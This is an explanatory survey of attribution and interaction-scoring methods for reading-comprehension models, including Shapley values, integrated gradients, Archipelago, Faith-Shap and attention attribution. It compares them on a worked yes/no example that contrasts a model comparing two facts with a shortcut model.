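# Explaining reading-comprehension models by interactions between input tokens

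## Why single-word scores fall short for question answering

A reading-comprehension model answers a question from a supplied text, called the context. The model takes the question and context as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to produce an answer. Often the answer is a span, a run of consecutive words from the context. To find the span, the network gives each token one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. For a question such as whether two bands come from the same country, the output is "yes" or "no".

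People who rely on a model's answer may want to know which parts of the input produced it. An attribution is a numerical score for how much a part of the input contributed to a prediction, and most methods give one such score to each token. Users usually see these scores as a heat map, in which the high-scoring words are coloured. This format probably does not suit question answering, because the task consists largely of relating a word in the question to a phrase in the context, or one fact in the context to another. Other methods therefore score pairs or groups of tokens. Whether those scores predict a model's behaviour any better has to be tested empirically.

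### Two datasets

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang et al., 2016) presented the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that paid crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span of the paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". To answer, a reader has to match the question's verb to the paragraph's and recognise that "under" marks a cause rather than a place. Such mismatches are common because the workers could not copy and paste and were urged to use their own words. In a hand-labelled sample of 192 questions, 64.1% differed in syntax from the sentence that held the answer, while only 13.6% required more than one sentence.

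For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and had them write 112,779 questions that each need both paragraphs to answer. In the dataset's "distractor" setting, the model receives the two paragraphs that the question writer saw and eight more found by keyword search.

Many of the questions are bridge questions, in which the first fact identifies the entity that the second fact is about. An example is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The question doesn't name the bridge, Buddy Hield. According to one paragraph, he was the tournament's most valuable player, and according to the other, he plays for the Sacramento Kings.

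Other questions compare two entities. Some of these are yes/no comparison questions, which ask whether the two share a property, such as "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" The yes/no form is chosen so that a reader must check both articles to answer without guessing. If the question asked which of the two bands is from the UK, the article on Iron Maiden would be enough.

Yang and colleagues classified a sample of 100 questions by hand and found that 42% were bridge questions, 27% were comparisons, and about 6% needed only one paragraph. Yes/no answers are rare. *KGCaRe*, a paper on question answering with automatically built knowledge graphs, still used HotpotQA as a benchmark in August 2026, and 25 of the 500 questions in its random sample had a yes/no answer.

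### Four ways to score one token at a time

Most attribution methods compare the model's output on the full input with its output when parts of the input are masked, meaning removed or replaced with a neutral symbol. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in the set S are left unmasked, for instance the probability it gives to its original answer.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME deletes random subsets of words from the input and records the model's output on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model that approximates the output as a sum of weights, one for each word still present. These weights are the per-token scores. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit, and a cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals. Ribeiro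 et al. also noted that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

LIME's choice of how much each copy counts is a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced it with a weighting derived from game theory and called the result SHAP. Its basis is the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Here the players are tokens. Put them in a random order, add them to an empty input one by one, credit each token with the change in output at the moment it arrives, and average over all possible orders. For a token i among n tokens this comes to

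φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The scores add up exactly to v(all) − v(none). Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive scoring rule satisfies three conditions at once: the scores sum to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit. The price is computation, since the exact value takes on the order of 2ⁿ runs of the model. Their approximation, Kernel SHAP, samples subsets and solves a LIME-style regression. It remains a reference point: Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, computed per-token Shapley scores for current models that answer questions about images, and trained a separate network to estimate them 187 times faster than Kernel SHAP.

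Integrated gradients deletes nothing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from an uninformative baseline x′, for text usually a sequence of all-zero vectors in place of the vectors that represent the words. They move in a straight line from there to the real input x and, at each step, take the gradient, the rate at which the output F changes with each input coordinate. The score is

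IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

Again the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. The integral can usually be approximated well enough in 20 to 300 steps, so the method takes far less computation than Shapley values. The two methods can disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, whereas the Shapley approach splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result, and they concede in their conclusion that integrated gradients does not address interactions between input features.

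*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduces DiffMask to address a problem with erasure, the search for the smallest part of the input that preserves the answer. Take the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and a passage on where both teams practised and slept. Erasure keeps little more than the answer span and discards even the question. The model still chooses that span because it has nothing else to choose, but this does not show that the question played no part when the model had the whole text. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias. DiffMask instead trains a small classifier, over a whole dataset, to predict from the network's internal vectors which tokens can be masked. The classifier learns to mask as many tokens as possible while keeping the output within a set margin of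 the original. A token's score is the expected chance that the classifier keeps it. In the Broncos example, the high scores fell on the question, the verb "practice" for both teams and all the place names that could have been the answer.

### What such scores had shown by 2020

Per-token scores did help researchers find flaws in models. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied integrated gradients with an empty question as the baseline and the rest of the input unchanged, so that all the credit went to question words. Many words that people would consider essential received almost none. A model that answers questions about images answered "very" when asked how symmetrical some white bricks were, and again when asked how spherical they were. It kept more than half of its accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color" from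 every question, although it also kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all.

The scores also had some predictive use. Mudrakarta and colleagues built empty phrases such as "in not a lot of words" from high-scoring generic words and placed them before the questions. Together, three such phrases cut the image model's accuracy from 61.1% to 19%. Three phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "answer this for me", cut it only to 46.9%.

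For reading comprehension, Mudrakarta and colleagues used an attack that Robin Jia and Percy Liang devised in 2017, which adds a sentence to the passage that resembles an answer to the question but isn't one. One SQuAD question asks whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV. The word "Super" had a low score, and adding a sentence about someone taking someone's place after "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer. Of 1,000 attacks, 508 worked. As they expected, attacks failed more often when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that scored high in the question. 63% of these attacks failed, compared with 40% of the others.

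The difference is real but modest. The percentages imply groups of roughly 400 and 600 cases, so using this rule to predict every case would have been right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting that the attack succeeds. The rule also uses more than single-token scores, because it checks whether a high-scoring question word has a counterpart in the added sentence, which is a relation between two words. *How much should you ask?* (2018) similarly concluded that models need little of the question, since they still answered correctly when only its keywords remained.

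Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, applied integrated gradients to each layer of a 12-layer version of BERT, a transformer. For each layer, they treated everything beneath it as a black box, scored all the passage words and examined the top five. On SQuAD, passage words that also occur in the question made up 22.9% of the top five at the first layer and 12.0% at the last, with a local peak of 18.9% at the ninth. From the first layer to the last, the share of answer words rose from 27.0% to 34.6%, and the share of words near the answer rose from 9.5% to 13.7%. On DuoRC, which has longer passages, the share of question words fell from 17.9% to 6.0%.

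Ramnath and colleagues concluded that the early layers relate the question to the passage and the later ones settle on the answer. This reading is sensible, but the scores don't establish it. A high score on a passage word that also appears in the question would be expected if the model matched the two occurrences, but the method didn't measure any connection between them. The results on "how many" and "how much" questions are even harder to interpret. The proportion of the passage's numbers that reached the top five, including wrong answers, rose from 5.6% at the first layer to 15.5% at the last, yet BERT got 87.35% of these questions exactly right. If the answer is "eight" and "four" also scores high, the scores alone don't show whether "four" competes with "eight" or helps the model rule "four" out.

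De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to a larger, 24-layer BERT on SQuAD and found that question tokens survived to higher layers than passage tokens did, which suggests that the question mattered a good deal. This differs somewhat from the finding about ignored words but does not refute it, since the models and methods are different. In the upper layers, DiffMask could mask more than 95% of all tokens and the model would still give its original answer over 90% of the time. The answer therefore often depends on very few tokens, and how those tokens interact remains an open question.

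### Both facts or either fact

Take two parts of an input and run the model with both, with only the first, with only the second and with neither. The interaction between them is

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none).

The interaction between two parts of the input is the effect of the first part when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If the two contribute independently, the interaction is zero. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, named reading comprehension as a task that should have many interactions, because a good model has to match question words to words in the paragraph.

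In the Iron Maiden question, the context contains two facts, that Iron Maiden is from the UK and that AC/DC is from Australia, and the right answer is "no". Let v be a model's confidence in "no", scaled to be 0 with neither fact in the text and 1 with both. Suppose one model compares the countries, so it needs both facts. A second model uses a shortcut and outputs "no" whenever the context names any country, so either fact is enough.

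| | Both facts needed | Either fact enough |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(Iron Maiden's country only) | 0 | 1 |
| v(AC/DC's country only) | 0 | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each fact | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

Two facts can be added in two orders, and each fact's score is its average effect on the output across both. In the comparing model, the first fact added changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each fact comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5. In the shortcut model, the first fact raises the output to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each fact again gets 0.5. The interaction, however, is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the comparing model and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the shortcut model.

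The heat maps are identical, but deleting the sentence about AC/DC affects the models differently. The comparing model's confidence drops to 0, while the shortcut model's stays at 1. With two inputs, removing one lowers the output by that input's Shapley value plus half the interaction, which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the comparing model and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the shortcut model. A third model, in which each fact independently adds 0.5, would have the same Shapley values but an interaction of zero, so its output would drop by 0.5. The Shapley values alone are therefore not enough to predict the drop.

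Integrated gradients also fails to distinguish the comparing model from the shortcut. If we write the comparing model as the smooth function x₁x₂ and the shortcut as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, then with a baseline of zero, the method gives each input 0.5 in both cases.

Some per-token scores do separate the two models. The simplest method is to remove one fact at a time and record the drop, which gives 1 and 1 for the comparing model and 0 and 0 for the shortcut. LIME's scores move in the same direction if it gives nearly all the weight to copies close to the original. But the two facts in the shortcut model then have the same score as a comma, even though the answer disappears when both are removed. De Cao and colleagues mention this failure as a known defect of leave-one-out scores. One number per fact cannot in general capture both the average effect and the effect of a single removal.

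Real inputs have hundreds of tokens, and the interaction between two of them depends on which others are present, so one has to average, and there is more than one way to do it. The older way is the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch extended to groups of any size in 1997, according to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018). For a single token, it equals the Shapley value. However, its scores need not add up to the model's output, so it lacks the convenient property that *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls interaction efficiency. In the comparing model, the scores add up to 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, although there is only 1 to distribute.

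Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley-Taylor index to fix this. It scores each token by its effect when added to an empty input. It scores each pair by its average interaction over random orderings of the tokens, measured each time with only the tokens that precede both members of the pair present. The comparing model then gets 0 for each fact and +1 for the pair, while the shortcut gets 1 for each fact and −1 for the pair, and both sets sum to 1. Like the Shapley value, the exact index requires a number of model runs that grows exponentially with input length. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore computed it only for a subset of tokens that already had high per-token scores, which could miss tokens that matter only in combination with others.

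### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a heat map for the Iron Maiden question highlights the two countries. Most people would find it convincing, since they would have used those words themselves. They would find it just as convincing if it were shown for the shortcut model. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer was correct.

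Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-annotated answers or highlights, because people can only report what a model ought to have used. De Cao and colleagues make the same point from an engineer's perspective. Attribution methods are often meant to find a model's defects, which usually occur where the model does not behave as people do.

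The remaining option is to treat an explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour and test it. A heat map implies that some tokens matter more than others, which can be tested by deleting the high-scoring tokens and seeing whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test relies on what they call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently, which they do not endorse. The comparing model and the shortcut model both violate it. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, have since tested interaction scores against per-token scores on yes/no comparison questions of this kind.

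Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no method should be expected to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is on each task. For example, a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

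## Archipelago: scoring groups of words by removing the rest

Archipelago explains a single prediction by dividing the input into groups of words and giving each group a score. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents it as a method for any model that a user can run, even without access to its internals, and tests it mainly on film reviews and photographs. ArchDetect finds the words that interact, and ArchAttribute scores each group of interacting words by blanking out everything else. This works reasonably well for a film review, where a phrase like "painfully funny" still means something on its own, but it is much riskier for question answering.

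### Finding words that interact

ArchDetect starts from the interaction, the quantity that distinguished the comparing model from the shortcut model. Tsang and colleagues trace the study of interactions to nineteenth-century agricultural research at Rothamsted, where John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert tested combinations of treatments instead of varying one at a time.

A sentence also contains other words, and the interaction between words i and j can depend on which of them are present. Let C be the set of other words left unmasked. The strength of the interaction in that context is

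ω(i, j; C) = [ v(C ∪ {i, j}) − v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C ∪ {j}) + v(C) ]².

For an input of n words there are 2ⁿ⁻² possible contexts, far too many to try. ArchDetect uses only two, the full input and the blank baseline, in which an underscore replaces every other word:

ω̄(i, j) = ½ [ ω(i, j; all other words) + ω(i, j; no other words) ].

Tsang and colleagues assume that this misses little, because an underscore means nothing and should not combine with particular words to create new effects. They tested it on BERT with film reviews and on an image classifier. Adding the blank context to the full one changed the list of top-ranked pairs considerably, but adding more contexts at random changed it much less.

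Testing every pair in an input of length n takes n² + n + 2 model runs, since different pairs share most of their runs. That is 242 runs for a 15-word review and 90,302 for a question and passage of 300 tokens. Later methods, such as *SPEX* (2025), avoid testing every pair.

The square in the formula prevents opposite effects from cancelling. Suppose a text contains three clues and any two are enough for the answer. Without the third clue, the interaction between the other two is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With it, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. These values average to zero, as if the two clues didn't interact, but their squares average to 1. The drawback is that squaring discards the sign of the interaction.

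ArchDetect then takes the strongest pairs and merges any that share a word. If "not" interacts with "bad" and "bad" with "very", the three words form one group. Words outside the selected pairs stay on their own. Merging is justified because whenever three words interact jointly, every pair among them interacts too. The reverse isn't true, and a merged group can even contain two words that don't interact with each other. A word in the question, such as "country", could interact with many words in the context, and merging would put them all in one group.

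On four artificial functions of 40 features each, ArchDetect ranked the interacting pairs perfectly. The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index also scored perfectly on one function, which consisted of simple products and sums, but did little better than chance on the other three. Those three contained terms that respond only when a whole block of features, usually 20, takes particular values. Random sampling of contexts almost never gives a whole block those values, whereas ArchDetect always tests the full block. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods were not designed for the contexts they had in mind.

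### Scoring a group on its own

ArchAttribute scores a group G by the change in output when the words in G appear alone on the blank baseline:

φ(G) = v(G) − v(none).

For "not very bad", the score of the group "very bad" comes from the input "_ very bad" and excludes the effect of "not".

The method has two formal properties, both of which require the groups to be disjoint. Completeness means the groups' scores add up to v(all) − v(none). Set attribution means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, each group's score is the value of its own function. For x₁x₂ + x₃, the first two inputs together get x₁x₂ and the third gets x₃. Both properties depend on ArchDetect having found every interaction. The published displays for sentences merge only the top three pairs, so some interactions may cross group boundaries, in which case the scores might not add up.

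On the Iron Maiden question, Archipelago gives identical explanations for the comparing model and the shortcut model, just as Shapley values did. The interaction between the two facts is +1 in the comparing model and −1 in the shortcut model, but Archipelago squares it, so ω = 1 in both. The group's score is also the same in both, 1 − 0 = 1. Archipelago does distinguish these models from one in which each fact independently adds 0.5, because there ω is zero and the facts stay separate. It can therefore show that two facts belong together, but not whether the model needs both or only one.

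Tsang and colleagues evaluated the scores on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences in which people have also rated individual phrases from negative to positive. For the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.286 for the Shapley-Taylor index and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index. Adding up the per-token scores from integrated gradients within each phrase gave a correlation of 0.737, so most of the agreement did not require an interaction method.

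This is also a test of plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, because it compares the scores with human labels instead of with the model's behaviour. The test favours ArchAttribute because people rated the sentiment of whole phrases, which is close to what φ measures. The two Shapley indices, by contrast, measure only the part of a phrase's effect that its words don't contribute separately.

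The closest competitor, sampling and occlusion, had a correlation of 0.794. It belongs to a family of methods that can score anything from single words to the whole sentence. Contextual decomposition, an early method in this family, splits a network's internal activations into a part due to the phrase and a part due to everything else. HEDGE, which Hanjie Chen and colleagues published in 2020, starts from the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the interaction is weakest. Trees of phrases suit sentiment analysis, but in reading comprehension a question word and the context word it matches can be hundreds of tokens apart, and both HEDGE and sampling and occlusion score only runs of adjacent words.

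### Rival definitions of a pairwise score

Four requirements determine the Shapley value for single tokens. The scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores (linearity), interchangeable tokens get equal scores (symmetry), a token that never changes the output gets zero (dummy), and the scores add up to the total change in output (efficiency). *Faith-Shap* explains that many rules satisfy all four for pairs of tokens, so every proposed index needs a further requirement.

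The Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency. In its place it requires that the score of a pair equal the change in one token's Shapley value when the other token goes from always absent to always present. The Shapley-Taylor index keeps efficiency and adds a rule for joint effects of three or more tokens, which must go to the pairs and never to the single tokens. Faith-Shap also keeps efficiency, but chooses the single and pairwise scores that best reproduce the model's output on all masked copies of the input:

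v(S) ≈ v(none) + sum of the scores of all tokens and pairs inside S.

The fit is a weighted regression with the same weights that produce ordinary Shapley values when there are no pairs.

All three pairwise scores are weighted averages of the unsquared four-output difference, but they weight contexts differently. In the weights below, n is the number of tokens in the input and c is the number of other tokens present.

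| Index | Weight of a context with c other tokens | Context sizes that count most |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | c! (n − c − 2)! / (n − 1)! | All sizes equally |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 c! (n − c − 1)! / n! | Nearly empty |
| Faith-Shap | 6 (c + 1)! (n − c − 1)! / (n + 1)! | About half full |

The choice can even change the sign of the score. *Faith-Shap* gives the example of eleven people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, but each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation, so one would expect a pairwise score near −0.1. The Faith-Shap index gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. When nobody else is present, adding a pair starts the task and raises the output from 0 to 1.9. Shapley-Taylor puts most weight on such nearly empty contexts, so its score is positive.

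The indices differ only in how they summarise the model's outputs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) notes that every pairwise index of this type is a linear combination of the same numbers, the Möbius coefficients. A group's coefficient is the part of its output that its smaller subgroups do not account for. ArchDetect's index is not a linear combination of these coefficients because it squares the differences.

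Faith-Shap also needed fewer model runs to reach a set accuracy on 15-word film reviews, about 890 compared with 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. However, Dhamdhere and colleagues have at least applied Shapley-Taylor to reading comprehension. With QANet, a model trained on SQuAD, they found an interaction between "percentage" in a question and "percent" in the paragraph. Per-token scores cannot show this type of match, but they presented it only as an example and did not test whether interaction scores predict the model's behaviour.

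Integrated Hessians uses derivatives instead of removing words. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to the integrated-gradients score itself, which measures how much token j affects the importance of token i:

Γ(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

The scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Networks built from straight-line pieces have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues first replace the bends with smooth curves, which requires no retraining.

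The method also leaves some of the joint effect with the individual inputs. For the comparing model, written as x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, it gives 0.5 to the pair and 0.25 to each fact, though neither fact has any effect alone. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage. They propose directional scores for how much one token changes the attribution of another that stays in place. These seem useful for question answering, where the question might determine which context word matters. However, if the attributions are Shapley values, the scores in the two directions are always equal and add up to the Shapley-Taylor score, so they can differ only under another attribution method. The paper's examples with Gemma 3, Google's language model, cover only a few prompts, and the paper describes that part of the work as qualitative.

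### What should "bad, awful" score?

Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 for a blank review, −2 for "bad", −2.5 for "awful" and −3 for both words together, which is a common pattern. The interaction between the two words is −3 + 2 + 2.5 + 0 = +1.5, although the phrase is plainly negative. ArchAttribute gives the whole phrase a score of −3.

Tsang and colleagues object to the positive score. They think non-additivity is a good way to find which words interact but a bad way to report what the words contribute. A user who sees "bad, awful" in the colour for positive sentiment will probably conclude that the model or the explanation is broken.

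Janizek and colleagues had already discussed the same pattern and considered it informative. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews and found that negative adjectives describing the same noun interacted positively. They attributed this to saturation, meaning that once a review contains one negative adjective, each additional one matters less. *Faith-Shap* reports a similar case with its own index. In a review that BERT correctly classified as negative, the words "appalling waste" had an interaction of +0.357.

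Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The −3 is the effect of the phrase by itself, while the +1.5 is needed to predict what happens if someone deletes a word. Removing "awful" raises the output only from −3 to −2, much less than the 2.5 by which "awful" lowers the output on its own. The scores −2, −2.5 and +1.5 together reproduce all four outputs, including the −3, but the −3 alone cannot be broken down into those scores. The non-additive score is therefore more useful for predicting a model's behaviour on changed inputs, provided that the reader also sees the single-word scores and knows how to combine them.

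Tsang and colleagues' argument is reasonable for a display meant for ordinary users. But in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) go further and suggest that an explanation matching people's intuition may sometimes be preferable to an exact account of why the model decided as it did. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against this trade-off. In question answering, the sign of an interaction distinguishes a model that compares two facts from one that accepts either.

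### When almost everything is blank

To score the group "same", "country", "UK" and "Australia", ArchAttribute gives the model a question with two words left and two paragraphs with one word left in each. The names of the bands are gone, so even a careful reader could not answer the question. If the answer is a span, the model may have only underscores to choose from.

The blank baseline also causes trouble, because ArchAttribute subtracts the model's output on it from the output for every group. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.8 by default, when every word is blank, and 0.9 for the actual question. By completeness, the scores of all the groups then sum to only 0.1, however decisive the two facts were. A sentiment model may also have a default, but a lone phrase is a much more normal input for it.

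*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why such inputs are a problem. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but for inputs unlike any in training, the output depends heavily on other factors, such as the model's random initial weights. The paper's simplest example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always produces the same input, a lone mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in this training, so the model could not have learned what to output for it, yet every explanation depends on that output.

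The size of the problem depends on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, and used the loss of accuracy as a rough measure of how unusual the altered inputs were for the model. The best two methods were inserting the mask symbol and changing the attention mask so that the model ignores the removed tokens. On film reviews, replacing BERT's word vectors with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask symbol. Hase and colleagues did not test Archipelago's underscores.

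They also propose a remedy, adding a randomly masked copy of each example to the training data with the same label. This made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. But it produces a new model, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain a model already in use.

Four of the six datasets, including BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), pair a query with a document. In these four, Hase and colleagues never removed any part of the query, because it determines how the model should process the document. Archipelago could likewise keep the question in every masked copy. The inputs would make more sense, but question words could no longer belong to a pair, so the explanation would not include links between question and context.

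Removal-based methods have a reasonable defence, part of which comes from Hase and colleagues. They concede that when replacing part of the input lowers a given model's confidence, the replacement clearly caused the drop. The model's output on a strange input is still a genuine output of that model, but it may not help to predict what the model does with normal questions.

The defence is strongest for the half of ArchDetect that uses the full input, because it removes at most two words at a time and so leaves more than 99% of a 300-token input intact. The defence does not apply to ArchAttribute or to the half of ArchDetect that uses a blank input. It is also weak for Shapley-Taylor, which puts about three quarters of its weight on contexts where fewer than half of the other tokens are present. Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index put about half of their weight on such contexts.

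Recent work mostly supports simple masking, though not for inputs as sparse as these. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* compared ways of removing the entire image from 100 questions about images, and attention masking came closest to running the model on the question text alone. The other methods still ranked the samples in nearly the same order by how much the model relied on language alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.947. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that results for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, changed little with the masking method. It uses attention masking for text and lists deleting the words or inserting a mask symbol as alternatives worth considering. Weighted Banzhaf scores are computed by keeping each token with a fixed probability, so a high probability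 would keep the masked inputs closer to normal text.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) claims more confidently that replacing "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask symbol cancels the word's meaning without creating an unnatural input. Hase and colleagues' single-word example is a direct counterargument, at least for models that have not learned what the symbol means.

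Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, keep Archipelago's separate detection and scoring steps but detect interacting pairs without removing anything, using second derivatives at the original input. They developed the method only for image classifiers, and they acknowledge that the derivatives can vanish where the output has levelled off. In a reading-comprehension model, that could happen whenever the model is highly confident in its answer.

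The concern about blank inputs matters in practice for questions about a text, since Archipelago did poorly on yes/no comparison questions in Ye, Nair and Durrett's test.

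## Attention attribution: scoring links between words inside the model

Attention attribution weakens connections inside the model while leaving every word of the question and the text in place. Unlike Archipelago, it requires access to the network's internals, but it avoids the nearly blank inputs that Archipelago uses to compute its group scores. Yaru Hao and colleagues published the method in 2021, and Ye and colleagues modified it for reading comprehension the same year. The method scores links between pairs of input positions, so it can give a question word and a context word a joint score.

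### What a link is

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the input and updates all the vectors layer by layer. At the start, the vector at a position represents only the word there and its place in the sequence. Attention then lets each position take in information from the others. From every position's current vector, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j, and converts the results into positive weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. Position i receives the average of the value vectors under these weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d as the length of a query vector, this is

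A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV.

The attention matrix A has a row for each receiving position and a column for each sending position. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys, values and attention matrix. The base-sized RoBERTa has 12 layers of 12 heads, and therefore 144 matrices. For a question and passage totalling 300 tokens, each matrix holds 90,000 links, or about 13 million across the model.

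Attention weights alone don't reliably explain how pairs of tokens affect the answer, because a weight only sets how much of a value vector passes along the link. If that vector is close to zero, or later layers don't use it, even a large weight has little or no effect on the answer.

Another problem is that infinitely many sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same output when the input has more tokens than a value vector has entries, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. For example, suppose three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3. Putting all the weight on the middle position gives an output of 2, and so does putting half on each of the outer positions, so the rest of the network receives the same number either way. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, while question-answering inputs often run to several hundred tokens, so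 the result often applies.

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the attention weights that cancels out, and call the remainder effective attention. Earlier research found that BERT's middle layers put a lot of weight on the separator token, which marks the end of a piece of text. This peak disappears in effective attention because it has no influence on what those layers compute.

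*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) partly answers the proof, which considers only the step that combines the value vectors. The weights must also come from queries and keys, and the paper finds that their identifiability depends heavily on the length of the key vectors. Some of the alternative weights may therefore be ones the model could never produce. This makes the weights less arbitrary than the proof suggests, but a weight the model does use may still not matter.

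Gradients help because they measure how the output responds to a change in a weight. Brunner and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set attention weights to zero one after another. Predictions changed sooner when the weights were ordered by a gradient-based attribution than when they were ordered by size. The models in this line of research were mostly older recurrent networks with a single layer of attention, so the result may not carry over fully to transformers.

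### Scaling all the attention at once

Hao and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the word vectors. Their baseline is a model in which all attention weights are zero. They multiply every weight by a factor α, raise α from 0 to 1, and take the gradient of the output F along the way:

Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA) / ∂A dα.

Here ⊙ means multiplying each link's average gradient by its real weight. In practice, a sum over 20 steps replaces the integral. The score for positions i and j is the sum of Attr(i, j) over all heads and layers.

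If the output of the three-position example is also the model's final output, each link's score is its weight times the value at the other end. With all the weight in the middle, the scores are 0, 2 and 0. With the weight split between the outer positions, they are 0.5, 0 and 1.5. Both sets add up to 2, but they should differ, because cutting the middle link would remove the whole output in the first case and nothing in the second.

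The method also takes little compute. It needs 20 runs of the model with gradients, however long the input is, while ArchDetect needs 90,302 runs without gradients for an input of 300 tokens.

To check the scores, Hao and colleagues used them to identify BERT's important attention heads, and found that they could prune the others with only a marginal loss of performance. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the pairwise scores. Brunner and colleagues cite two studies from 2019 which found that only a small number of BERT's heads have a relevant effect on the output, so even a crude ranking might pass this test. Pruning also tests whole heads, each containing tens of thousands of links, so a method could rank the heads correctly and still give a high score to the wrong pair of words.

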